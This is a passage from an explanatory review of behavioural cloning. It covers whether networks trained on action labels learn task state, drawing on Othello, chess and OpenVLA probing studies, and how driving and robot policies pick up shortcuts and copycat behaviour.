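With fewer demonstrations, the clustering was weaker and the policies performed worse. Qi and colleagues then trained the encoder to form the clusters before training the whole policy on actions, which improved performance by 10% to 35%. The improvement suggests that, with few demonstrations, the encoder had not learned everything useful about the block's position from the action labels. Because the extra step used the position classes as labels, the improvement doesn't show what training on action labels alone can achieve.

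### What happens without the action labels

Another way to test what action labels contribute is to remove them from a policy that has a second training target. *JEPA Policy* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained robot policies to predict both the demonstrator's next actions and the network's own representation of the camera images 0.2 seconds later. (JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture.) The encoder could make the second prediction trivial by giving every image the same representation. This collapse would be more drastic than neural regression collapse, because the activations would not even encode the label. The action loss should prevent it, since a policy that represents every scene identically can't choose different actions.

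An audit covered 84 saved networks from policies for seven tasks, with three random seeds each, and from matching policies trained on actions alone. Its main measure was the share of variance outside the 32 strongest directions, with 0.05 set in advance as the boundary for a low-dimensional representation. It found no complete collapse and no systematic contraction to that boundary, but the encoder touched or crossed it on two tasks, and the part of the network that predicts the future did so on two others. The encoders trained on actions alone gave similar results, including on the two tasks where the other encoder reached the boundary.

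When Xu and colleagues removed the action loss, the share of the encoder's variance outside the 32 directions fell from 0.170 to 0.0014. Its effective rank, roughly the number of directions with substantial variance, fell from 181 to 24. The average cosine similarity between the representations of two images rose from 0.021 to 0.918, where 1 means they point in the same direction. This is direct evidence that the action loss kept the representation from contracting, but it comes from one task and one seed.

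Xu and colleagues considered even this collapse incomplete. In a test with 256 candidates, the network without action labels picked out the correct future representation 97.6% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the normal network. Its representations varied little, but the remaining differences carried enough information to tell them apart. A network's ability to predict its own future representation is therefore poor evidence that it has learned the features a robot needs.

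Predicting the future also helped the policies. Across nine simulated tasks, the average success rate was 83.0% with both targets and 77.4% with actions alone. Diffusion Policy, which generates actions by removing random noise over many steps, reached 75.1%. These figures are inflated because they use the best of 30 checkpoints from each run. With the last checkpoint, the gain over actions alone was still about five percentage points (67.5% against 62.5%). In 630 trials over five tasks on physical robots, the success rate was 66.9% with both targets, 54.7% with actions alone, and 31.8% and 18.7% for two versions of Diffusion Policy. The advantage over actions alone in the robot trials was not statistically significant.

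Future prediction seems to help only when it changes the layers that produce the actions. When a separate branch of the network predicted the future, the average in simulation was 76.3%, no better than with actions alone. In a single-seed comparison on eight tasks, preventing the future-prediction error from adjusting the shared layers lowered the average from 82.8% to 73.1%, compared with 73.8% for training on actions alone. Action labels kept the representation from collapsing but left it less useful for control than it could be.

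### What a probe would find at different depths

These findings suggest that a probe's result depends heavily on the layer. In the invented steering law from earlier, $1/r = c - 0.01e - 0.1h$, the steering value depends on curvature $c$, offset $e$ and heading error $h$. If these vary independently, with standard deviations of 0.005, 0.5 metres and 0.02 radians, they contribute variances of 25, 25 and 4 millionths to the steering value, for a total of 54 millionths.

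If a middle layer encodes curvature, offset and heading separately, linear probes can recover each one with an $R^2$ of 1. A perfectly collapsed last layer encodes only the steering value, so the best linear probe has an $R^2$ of 25/54 (0.46) for curvature or offset and 4/54 (0.07) for heading. A researcher who probed only that layer might conclude that the network had learned something about offset and almost nothing about heading, although it had computed both exactly. The 0.46 would also be misleading, because a probe given only the steering output would score the same.

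NVIDIA's saliency maps come from the convolutional layers, which are separated from the steering output by three fully connected layers. If representations collapsed at the very end of the network, the convolutional layers could still contain the road features that the maps seem to show, so the collapse would be a poor reason to reject the 2016 claim.

A late layer should be less useful for other tasks for the same reason, but how much less depends on the task. The second driver in the previous section steered by $c - 0.005e - 0.1h$. With the variances above, a linear function of the first driver's steering would predict the second driver's steering with an $R^2$ of 0.90, so even a fully collapsed layer would be nearly good enough for that task. The same layer would be almost useless for estimating the heading error.

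This consequence for reuse is an inference, because none of these five studies took a network cloned from steering, froze it at different depths and trained each part for a new driving task. Results from classification point the other way, since Andriopoulos and colleagues (2025) cite studies in which stronger collapse went with better transfer to new tasks. The width of the label may explain the difference. A collapsed classifier with 1,000 classes can keep 999 dimensions, while a collapsed steering layer keeps one. Training on a new task could also use the small variance that remains in an imperfectly collapsed layer, so such a layer may be more reusable than its noise share suggests.

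## Do networks trained only to predict moves or robot actions learn the state of the task?

Board games offer a cleaner test than driving of whether action labels alone can produce a representation of the task's current state. Training a network to predict a player's next move is also behavioural cloning. A short program can work out the position of every piece from the list of moves, and the rules determine which moves are legal, so a probe's output can be checked against the true state of the game. Checking whether a steering network encodes the road is harder, partly because there is no agreed description of a road to compare a probe's output with.

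### Recovering an Othello board from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the middle. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can alter several squares.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on Othello games written as lists of squares. Each move was one of 60 tokens, the units a language model takes in and predicts. The network started from random weights and was not given the board, the rules or the colours of the discs. It learned from 20 million games in which a program made random legal moves.

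On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To check whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without the games that began with it. This removed a quarter of the game tree, but the error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes had error rates above 20%, not much better than the 27% to 29% they had on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7% on the network's seventh layer, compared with 26.2% on an untrained network, so the probe was not simply computing the board state by itself.

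Next, Li and colleagues adjusted the network's activations until the probe decoded a different colour for one square. They then compared the $N$ legal moves on the altered board with the network's $N$ most probable moves, counting both missing and illegal moves as errors. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked just as well on positions that no legal game could reach, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network therefore used the board state that the probe decoded, and memorised positions cannot explain the result.

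### Black and white, or mine and yours

The linear probes failed because they were trained to predict whether each disc was black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, fitted linear probes to the same network to predict whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Their best probe was 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% for linear probes that predicted colour.

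Let $s$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $p$ be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black when $sp = 1$ and white when $sp = -1$. If all four combinations are equally common, this product is uncorrelated with both $s$ and $p$, so no weighted sum of the two can predict the colour. A linear probe could still identify the empty squares and guess the colours of the rest. About half the squares are occupied on average over a game, so this would give an accuracy of about 75%, which is what the black-and-white probes achieved.

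A failed linear probe for a road's curvature could mislead in the same way.

The new description also made the edits simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a fixed vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at each layer instead of adjusting the activations step by step. Flipping a disc this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing one reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

However, the network's representation of the board does not fully explain how it finds legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves could often be decoded from an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and more of them are legal moves. Editing the board representation still changed the predicted moves at this stage, so the network may combine it with shortcuts that do not need the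 whole board.

### Chess learned from human games

Random games are unusual demonstrations because the demonstrator is not trying to win. Li and colleagues also trained a network on about 112,000 games from human Othello championships. Its top predicted move was illegal 5.17% of the time, and the best nonlinear probe had an error rate of 9.4%.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the problem was too little data. He trained transformers only to predict the next character in 16 million human chess games from Lichess, written in standard chess notation. The larger network, with 16 layers, played legal moves 99.8% of the time. Linear probes identified the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% on an untrained network.

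Karvonen then edited the network's activations to remove a piece it was about to move, leaving the written game unchanged. The edit raised the share of the larger network's moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. Without the edit, the illegal moves were typically moves of the missing piece. In one example, the edit also made the encoding of other pawns less distinct. But the experiment shows that networks can learn and use a representation of the board from human demonstrations.

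The chess network also encoded the players' skill, as measured by Elo ratings, which estimate strength from results. A linear probe could tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. In games that started from 20 random moves, adding a vector for high skill to the activations raised the larger network's win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%.

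This makes sense for a cloned policy, because a strong player and a weak player often choose different moves in the same position. Knowing who is acting helps predict the action, as with the two drivers who corrected offsets differently. The chess network could infer skill from earlier moves, but a steering network that receives one frame at a time has little evidence of the driver's style.

### Why game moves are richer labels than steering

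These results show that action labels can be enough for a network to learn the state of a task. They are weaker evidence about steering, because the labels, inputs and data all differ.

An Othello move is one of 60 tokens, but the network has to predict a probability for every token. If the demonstrator picks uniformly among $N$ legal moves, the ideal prediction gives each of them a probability of $1/N$ and every other move zero. The prediction therefore indicates whether each of the 60 moves is legal, and the legality of different moves depends on different lines of discs. This resembles the yes-or-no tasks of Vafidis and colleagues, whereas a steering network has to predict only one average.

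An Othello network receives only the moves as input, so it has to construct the board from them. A camera image already shows the lane, and the lane's position may be fairly easy to decode even from an untrained network. An accurate probe for the Othello board is therefore stronger evidence of learning than an equally accurate probe for lane position would be.

The Othello network also had far more data. Its 20 million games of up to 60 moves provide as many as 1.2 billion labels, compared with NVIDIA's 2.6 million frames before selection. Every move in the random games is legal, whereas a human driver's steering is noisy. We should expect a steering network to learn a less complete representation of its task, even if both networks learn by the same process.

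### A coherent board or a set of local rules?

A network can also predict legal moves without keeping track of the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example based on Connect-4. Players drop discs into seven columns until all are full, and any column with space is a legal move. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that ignores the board and always gives each column a probability of 1/7 makes a legal prediction in more than 99% of positions.

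Two states may allow the same next move but differ in which moves are possible later. Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations. Their compression test takes two move orders that lead to the same board and checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after both. The network accepts a continuation if it gives every move in the sequence a probability above 1%. Their distinction test takes two different boards and checks whether the network accepts the continuations legal on one but not the other. Precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are correct, and recall is the share of true distinctions that the network makes.

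They applied these tests to the two Othello networks from Li and colleagues. They also replaced some of each network's moves with other legal moves, which they called detours, and checked whether the rest of the game stayed legal.

| Network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid games with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |
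| Trained on championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 | not given |

The network trained on random games passed every test, which supports the claim that it tracks the board. The network trained on championship games failed badly, even though every game it produced without detours was valid.

The compression test may be too strict for a policy cloned from people. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 1.5% after one move order and 0.8% after another that leads to the same board. It fails the test because the two values lie on opposite sides of the 1% threshold. But both predictions could be right, because the order of moves may reveal something about the player, as it did in chess. The detour results do not have this problem, since they only require legal moves.

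Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in transformers trained on routes through Manhattan. Given a start, a destination and the directions so far, the networks predicted the next direction. One trained on shortest paths gave a valid next turn almost every time, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection with 91% accuracy. Yet the network's compression score was only 0.10. Replacing 1% of its directions at random with other valid ones cut the share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, while a network trained on random walks stayed at 99%.

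The amount of data is unlikely to explain all of this. A larger network trained on 31 million noisy shortest paths scored 0.05 on compression, no better than the one trained on 2.9 million exact ones. The kind of data may matter more, because random walks and random games contain actions that competent people rarely take. NVIDIA's shifted and rotated images similarly added situations that competent drivers rarely get into.

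Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, instead test how a trained network generalises when given a small new task that depends only on the state. For a board game, they assign each board a random label of 0 or 1, train the network further on some move lists labelled by the boards they lead to, and record its predictions for other move lists. They repeat this with many random labellings, then check whether move lists that lead to the same board tend to get the same prediction and whether those that lead to different boards tend to get different ones.

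Vafa and colleagues (2025) found that Othello networks generalised more according to which next moves were legal than according to the full board. The networks tended to treat two boards with the same legal moves alike, even if the discs were arranged differently. In a separate experiment, a transformer accurately predicted the orbits of simulated planets, but when the researchers trained it further to predict forces, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity. They conclude that such networks rely on rules specific to each task.

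For Othello, this conclusion is compatible with the earlier edits to the board. The training label depends only on which moves are legal, just as a steering label depends only on the required curvature. A network might compute the board in its middle layers and then keep mostly the legal moves near its output. Further training could build on those late features, even though the network used the board to compute them. Training a new output on the middle layers alone could test this explanation.

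*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) defends the claim that these networks learn the board. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned very similar board features, which matched the board with up to 99% accuracy in an unsupervised test. This makes it less likely that the original result was peculiar to one architecture. But it does not address the objection from Vafa and colleagues (2024), whose route networks also encoded their current location accurately and still failed when the route changed.

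### Does a robot policy predict what its actions will do?

In the strict sense, a world model predicts how the environment will change depending on which action is taken. A network that only encodes the current Othello board does not meet this definition, although people often use the term for any internal representation of the environment.

In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) looked for a world model in OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter network that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. OpenVLA was trained by behavioural cloning on recorded robot demonstrations, although the paper describes the training as reinforcement learning.

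The study used 400 episodes, with 66,931 time steps in total, from four sections of a robot benchmark called LIBERO. At each step, the researchers averaged the embeddings of the image patches to get one list of numbers, $e_t$, that described the scene. (An embedding is the list of numbers that a network uses to represent an input.) They then fitted linear and nonlinear probes to activations from layers 7, 15, 22 and 30. The probes had to predict the change in the scene after $K$ steps,

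$$\Delta e = e_{t+K}-e_t,$$

with $K$ set to 1, 3, 10 or 30.

The best probes had an $R^2$ between 0.09 and 0.18 for one step, and between 0.52 and 0.67 for 30 steps. They did better than probes fitted to the raw embeddings in every section and at every time span. The middle layers generally gave the best results. Molinari and colleagues concluded that OpenVLA has an internal world model.

The rise in $R^2$ over longer spans does not require one. Suppose a component of the embedding has the same variance at every step, and its values at times $t$ and $t+K$ have a correlation of $\rho$. The best linear prediction of its change from its present value alone has

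$$R^2=\frac{1-\rho}{2}.$$

$R^2$ is 0.05 when $\rho$ is 0.9 and 0.25 when $\rho$ is 0.5. As the scene drifts further from its starting point, $\rho$ falls and $R^2$ rises, because unusually high values tend to fall and unusually low ones tend to rise. A probe can use this tendency without any information about the robot's actions.

The comparison with raw embeddings helps, because probes on those embeddings can exploit the same effect. But it slightly favoured the activations, because their reported score for each layer was the best of four kinds of probe, two of which also received the raw embeddings, while the baseline was the best of two. The permutation tests, which refitted probes after shuffling the labels, show that the probes predicted the labels better than chance, but not that the information came from a world model.

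A more serious problem is that the policy's chosen action could account for the advantage over raw embeddings. Suppose the arm moves sideways by $a$ centimetres, and this changes one component of the scene embedding by $3a$. OpenVLA has to compute $a$ to output it, so its activations will encode $a$ at some point. A linear probe can then learn to multiply $a$ by 3 and predict the change perfectly. The probe would supply the rule that connects the movement to its effect, so the policy need not contain it. A probe on the raw embeddings would do worse because it would also have to predict OpenVLA's action.

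A fairer baseline would give a probe both the raw embeddings and the chosen action. If OpenVLA's activations still predicted the change better, that would suggest they contained more than the current scene and the action. Even then, the extra information might describe the policy's next few planned movements, particularly over 30 steps.

It is also unclear how much of the result comes from action labels, because OpenVLA learned from images and text before robot demonstrations. An early checkpoint gave weaker evidence than the finished model, which suggests that further robot training contributed. Using the same probes on the model before any robot training would give a better comparison. OpenVLA's actions also have several dimensions, so its labels are less narrow than a steering angle.

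The researchers did not test whether editing OpenVLA's activations changed the robot's behaviour, and they note that averaging over image patches prevented such experiments. The study therefore shows that the activations help to predict what will happen when OpenVLA acts as usual, but not that OpenVLA can predict what would happen if it acted differently.

### What successful imitation requires

Richens and colleagues argued in 2025 that an agent that is competent across many goals must contain a world model. If an agent can move an object left or right on request, for instance, an observer can infer from its choices which action it associates with each outcome. The more goals the agent can achieve, the more the observer can infer about the effects of its actions.

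The argument does not apply to a network cloned for a single task. A steering network such as PilotNet takes no goal as input, and staying in a lane shows only that it can choose suitable actions for lane keeping. It might steer left whenever the lane centre is to the left without representing where the car will be afterwards. OpenVLA is closer to the kind of agent in the argument because it follows instructions, but carrying out a limited set of demonstrated tasks is not the same as competence across many goals.

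Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, asks what cloning would learn with unlimited data and perfect training. With a log-likelihood loss, the ideal policy is $p(a \mid h)$, the demonstrator's distribution of actions given everything the policy has observed so far, $h$. If the demonstrator makes a mistake in a certain situation 20% of the time, the ideal clone does too.

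Making the policy predict the future before it acts does not change this. Some robot policies first predict a future $y$, such as the next few camera images, and then infer the action that would go with it. If such a policy learns perfectly from the same demonstrations and samples from its predictions, its actions have the distribution

$$\int p(y \mid h)\,p(a \mid h,y)\,dy=p(a \mid h).$$

This is the same distribution as before. Predicting the future may still help a real network learn from limited data, as it seemed to in Xu and colleagues' experiments. But better performance is not evidence that the network compares the effects of different actions.

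Demonstrations may not contain the information needed for that comparison. In Yu's example, the demonstrator always chooses the first of two actions, which has a value of 1/2. The second action has a value of 1 in one possible world and 0 in the other. The demonstrations are identical in both worlds, so a learner has to choose the second action with the same probability, $q$, in each. Its average loss compared with the best action is $(1-q)/2$ in the first world and $q/2$ in the second. Whatever $q$ is, one of these losses is at least 1/4. A perfect clone always chooses the first action, so its loss in the first world is 1/2. A learner could find out which world it is in by trying the second action once.

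For driving, the second action might be pulling onto a grass verge that no driver in the recordings used. The verge could be firm or hide a ditch, and footage from cars that stayed on the road can't show which, however much of it there is. Even if the demonstrator tries every action, the recordings are not always enough, because the demonstrator may have chosen between actions using information hidden from the learner.

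Yu's results concern a policy's behaviour and what one can infer from its training data. They show that we cannot infer from successful imitation that a network computes the effects of actions internally, although they do not rule out that it happens to do so.

### Encoding the present and predicting consequences

The Othello network trained on random games comes closer to a world model in the strict sense than the robot or steering networks. Its input is a list of moves, so a researcher can add any legal move and examine the board that the network encodes next. The training games also covered a wide range of legal moves, and the program that chose the moves had no hidden information about their effects, so observing what follows a move is enough to learn what it does.

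The championship games met these conditions less well. Expert players rarely make bad moves, so their games contain few examples of what happens after one. This may be one reason the championship network failed so quickly when some of its moves were replaced.

PilotNet's early training data contained even less evidence about the consequences of steering. Each example paired an image with a steering value but did not include the next image. The network also received no proposed steering value as input, so its activations depend only on the current image and are the same whichever way the car then turns.

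A probe might still use PilotNet's activations to predict where the car will be two seconds later. But to predict a different position for each possible steering value, the probe itself would have to supply the rule for how steering moves the car. PilotNet could have learned to represent the road's position well without learning what would happen if it steered differently.

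## When does the network learn the wrong cue?

A steering network can predict its labels accurately without using the road if something else in the images predicts them just as well. In 2019, PilotNet's scores in simulation kept rising while its driving on real roads became less stable, because the network was steering partly by distortions that NVIDIA's image processing had left in the training data.

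A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in deployment. Many shortcuts involve causal confusion, in which a policy relies on something that accompanied the demonstrator's action but did not cause it.

### Why a low loss does not rule out a shortcut

Take a straight road where the driver steers by $-0.01e$, with $e$ the car's offset to the right of the lane centre in metres, as in the invented law used earlier. A fence runs beside the road at a fixed distance from the lane, so a network can also estimate the offset from the fence. Call that estimate $n$. In every training frame $n = e$, so the policies

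$$f = -0.01\,\bigl[\alpha e + (1-\alpha)\,n\bigr]$$

all make the same predictions and have the same loss, whatever the value of $\alpha$. Held-out frames from the same road do not separate them either. On another road, where the fence stands half a metre closer to the lane, $n$ is wrong by half a metre and the car settles $(1-\alpha)/2$ metres from the centre. With $\alpha = 0.2$, that is 40 centimetres.

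A correlate can even predict the steering angle better than the cause does. If fog hides the lane markings in some frames but the fence remains visible, a policy that uses the fence has a lower loss than one that uses the markings.

Training also tends to favour whichever cue is easier to use. Suppose a linear network must output $s$ from two inputs, $x_1 = s$ and $x_2 = 3s$, either of which would be enough on its own. Both weights start at zero, and each training step changes a weight in proportion to the error times that weight's input, so $w_2$ grows three times as fast as $w_1$. The error reaches zero when $w_1 + 3w_2 = 1$, which gives $w_1 = 0.1$ and $w_2 = 0.3$. The stronger input, $x_2$, then supplies 90% of the output. If $x_1$ came from the road edge and $x_2$ from a row of bright banners, removing the banners would reduce the steering output to a tenth of the correct value.

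Deep networks are more complicated, but the same tendency seems to hold. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that neural networks learn simpler patterns first. It argues that networks also prefer cues that vary more across the data, and supports this with an analysis of linear models.

### How PilotNet came to steer by distortions

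By 2019 PilotNet produced a path instead of a steering value, and its label was the path the human driver had taken. Bojarski and colleagues still warped images for training and in the simulator, which distorted poles and other upright objects.

The distortion of a pole shows how far and in which direction the view has moved from the camera's real position. For a shifted image, the label was the path back to the human driver's route. A network could predict that path without using the lane, by finding the direction that would reduce the distortions. In the simulator, this keeps the car close to the human's route, which earns a high score as long as the human drove well. On a real road, the images don't have these distortions, so the network can't use them to steer.

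The first hint came from a test set that mistakenly included clips in which the human driver changed lanes. Networks trained only to stay in their lane performed perfect lane changes on these clips, so they must have been getting the driver's route from something other than the lane.

To measure the effect, the team drove the same route on the Garden State Parkway twice, once close to the left edge of a lane and once close to the right edge of the same lane. It then ran each network in the simulator on both recordings. A network that steers by the road should take the same position in the lane both times, while one that steers by the distortions should follow the human to the left and then to the right. The team called this tendency model affinity to perturbation artifacts (MAPA) and scored it as

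$$\text{MAPA} = \frac{1}{2}\left|\frac{y_L-\bar y}{y_{HL}}+\frac{y_R-\bar y}{y_{HR}}\right|\times 100\%$$

where $y_L$ and $y_R$ are the network's average offsets from the lane centre on the left-biased and right-biased recordings, $\bar y$ is the average of the two, and $y_{HL}$ and $y_{HR}$ are the human's offsets. Offsets to the left are positive.

Suppose the human drove 1 metre to the left and then 1 metre to the right, and the network's offsets were 0.5 and −0.5 metres. Then $\bar y = 0$ and the score is ½ (0.5 + 0.5) = 50%, so the network moved half as far as the human did. A network with offsets of 0.7 and −0.3 metres gets the same score, because subtracting $\bar y$ removes its constant drift of 0.2 metres to the left. A network that scores zero is therefore unaffected by the distortions, but it may still drive badly.

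Networks trained on human paths and tuned for high simulator scores often had MAPA scores above 50%. When the team instead used lane centres marked by people as labels, the scores fell below 5%, and the team reports excellent driving on the road. The new labels made the shortcut less accurate, because the distortions show only how far a view is from the driver's path, and human drivers typically strayed from the lane centre with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. A network that relied on the distortions alone would misplace the lane centre by about that much, so using the road lowers the loss.

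This is strong evidence of what the network used, because the human's position changed while the road stayed the same, but it does not identify which distortions mattered. Bojarski and colleagues saw the effect even on artificial images of a perfectly flat world, where no pole can lean, and suspected that the cause was subtle differences between pixels that people cannot see. A saliency map would be unlikely to make such a cue obvious to a viewer.

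The 2016 network also learned from warped images, so it could have learned the same shortcut. That shortcut would not explain how the car stayed in its lane on real roads. But a good score in a simulator that uses the same warping is poor evidence that a network has learned to find the road.

The car had trouble with the changed fencing on the 2017 demonstration course, and this did not depend on warping. The training footage from the course covered paved, gravel and grass surfaces, which made the surface a less reliable cue but did not separate the lane's position from that of the fences. Retraining with different objects around the track separated the two.

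### When more information makes a policy worse

A wrong cue can also come from the demonstrator's own actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two imaginary driving networks. Both receive the same images of the road, but only the first network's images show the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both networks predict the recorded braking well. But the first learns to brake when the light is on, so when it drives by itself it doesn't brake, because the light stays off until it does. The second has to use what is visible on the road, such as a pedestrian in front of the car, and drives properly.

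The first network's mistake would matter little in ordinary supervised learning, because the light and the braking also occur together in the test recordings. But when the network drives, its own actions determine whether the light comes on, so the relationship it learned no longer holds.

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the input. In the games, they displayed it as a small number in a corner of the screen. All the policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations, but those given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform the tasks as well as the others or never did. In Pong, adding the previous action lowered both the prediction error and the game score.

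They also point to a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's past positions had a lower validation perplexity, a measure of prediction error, than a network without them (0.83 against 0.99). But it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and needed more than twice as many interventions (2.94 against 1.30). The numbers of interventions and collisions varied a lot, so the difference in distance is clearer evidence that it drove worse.

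The proposed remedy is to find out which inputs matter by intervening. In a task where a car must climb out of a valley, the inputs are the car's position, its speed and its previous action. Any of these could be a cause of the demonstrator's action, so there are 2³ = 8 possible combinations. The method trains one network on all of them by randomly hiding inputs and indicating which ones are hidden. It then tries different combinations in the task and keeps the one that earns the highest reward. Alternatively, it can choose a combination using the demonstrator's advice on what to do in situations where the combinations lead to the most different actions.

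Trying the policies in the task identified the true causes after tens of attempts, both on this task and on a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. It also recovered most of the lost performance in the Atari games. Asking the demonstrator helped on the two control tasks but not in the games, perhaps because agreeing with an expert is an imperfect measure of playing well.

For a road image, the method needs a list of separate factors, such as the lane's position and the colour of the sky, and must be able to hide each one without hiding the others. Even in the valley task, the method performed worse when the three inputs were mixed. It also needs either a safe place to try bad policies or a demonstrator who can answer questions, whereas behavioural cloning needs only recordings, which is part of its appeal.

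Steering networks can show the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Explorations and Lessons Learned in Building an Autonomous Formula SAE Car* (Zadok, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019), a modified PilotNet learned to steer a student-built race car between traffic cones. It stayed on a simulated test track for five minutes when it also received the speed, throttle, brake and previous steering angle, and for six minutes without them. Adding images from shifted camera positions then increased this to three hours, so the extra inputs were a much smaller problem than the lack of recovery examples.

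### Repeating the previous action

In the copycat problem, a common form of causal confusion, the policy repeats the previous action instead of responding to the scene. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, expect this when the demonstrator's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can recover past actions from its inputs, for example by comparing successive frames.

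Suppose a driver waits at a red light for ten seconds and then drives for ten seconds, recorded at ten frames per second. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action is right in 199 of the 200 frames and wrong only in the one where the driver responds to the green light. When the policy controls the car, the previous action is its own, so a car stopped at the light never starts.

Wen and colleagues looked for copying in six simulated robots. They hid the robots' speeds, so a policy needed two successive observations to estimate them. Then they measured how well a small network could predict each action from the nine before it. On Hopper, the mean squared error was 0.0086 for the demonstrator's actions and 0.0011 for the cloned policy's. The clone was more predictable than the demonstrator on all six robots, and it performed worse where this difference was greater.

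They then trained the policy against a second network that predicted the previous action from the policy's internal features. The second network also received the current action, so that training did not penalise the policy for keeping information that the two actions share. On Hopper, this raised the error in predicting the demonstrator's next action about tenfold, from 0.0009 to 0.0095, but more than doubled the reward, from 293 to 683. Limiting how much information the features could carry increased the reward further, to 1,086, compared with the demonstrator's 1,780.

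However, a policy with two observations did better than one with a single observation on five of the six robots. On a simulated running robot, adding the second observation raised the average reward from −38 to 820. Past observations can provide both necessary information and a shortcut, so removing them isn't always the right remedy. Wen and colleagues also acknowledged that their method had not yet significantly improved performance on tasks with images.

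PilotNet's early design avoided much of this risk because it received one frame at a time and no record of earlier steering. However, a single frame gave it no way to measure how fast anything was moving.

### Stopping and failing to restart

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar failure in a network that controlled both speed and steering in the CARLA simulator. The network received a camera image, a navigation command and the car's current speed. In the training data, a stationary car almost always stayed stationary in the next frame, because it was waiting at a light or behind another car. The network learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, so it stopped too often and then had difficulty starting again.

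Whether to brake depends partly on the car's current speed, so Codevilla and colleagues kept the speed input but also trained the shared image layers to predict the speed. This encouraged the network to encode visible reasons for moving or waiting, such as free space ahead or the state of a traffic light, and reduced its dependence on the speed input.

Removing the speed input does not solve the problem if the network can infer speed from several frames. In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained CARLA policies on the current frame and six earlier ones, without a speed reading. Many of the failures were again cars that had stopped for an obstacle and did not restart.

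They tested what these policies relied on by replacing the six earlier frames with copies of the current one, so that the car seemed to have been standing still. They did this only when the car was moving and the policy had chosen to keep going. The ordinary policy now chose to stop in 40.88% of cases, although the current image was unchanged.

Their own design reduced this to 16.18%. One branch of the network receives all seven frames and learns to predict only how the action changes, so retaining the previous action itself does little to improve its predictions. A second branch combines the first branch's features with the current frame to choose the action. Some of the remaining stops may be a response to an unrealistic input, because other traffic would normally have moved between frames. But both policies received the same kind of altered input, so this alone can't explain the difference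 between them.

The new design also drove better. In dense traffic in the training town and weather, it completed 52 of 100 episodes on average, compared with 34 for the ordinary policy with seven frames and 13 with one. History helped the ordinary policy despite the copying, as it did for most of Wen and colleagues' robots.

### Do newer planners and larger data sets avoid the problem?

More recently, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, studied a planner that predicts a car's path from a map and one second of past movement. They tested it in closed loop in 3,888 recorded traffic scenarios from the Waymo Open Dataset. They then created 9,096 scenarios by keeping the same first second and setting new destinations, such as a left turn where the driver had gone straight.

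The planner completed 51.0% of the original scenarios but only 20.6% of those in the new set. The second figure understates the planner's ability, because the planner chose its most probable path without regard to the destination. When Zhou and colleagues instead chose the predicted path that came nearest to the destination, the planner completed 30.8% of the new set. The remaining gap could reflect copying from the first second of movement. But the new destinations were also less typical of the training data, and some may have been harder to reach, so the gap doesn't measure the copycat problem alone.

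Zhou and colleagues then combined the planner's internal features with reinforcement learning, which gave the policy the destination and rewarded progress towards it. Completion rose to 49.6% and the share of cars that got stuck fell from 44.7% to 1.3%, but collisions rose from 15.6% to 22.3% and off-road driving from 8.9% to 26.8%. Without the planner's features, reinforcement learning reached only 4.1% completion, so imitation had apparently produced useful features even though the planner's own output handled the new destinations poorly.

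Xing and colleagues found shortcuts in policies trained on far more varied tasks than lane keeping. These generalist policies control robot arms from camera images and written instructions, and many learn from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million recorded episodes. In a simulated scene, three such policies were told to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part of the collection. All three consistently tried to pick up a can of cola instead, a task from a different part.

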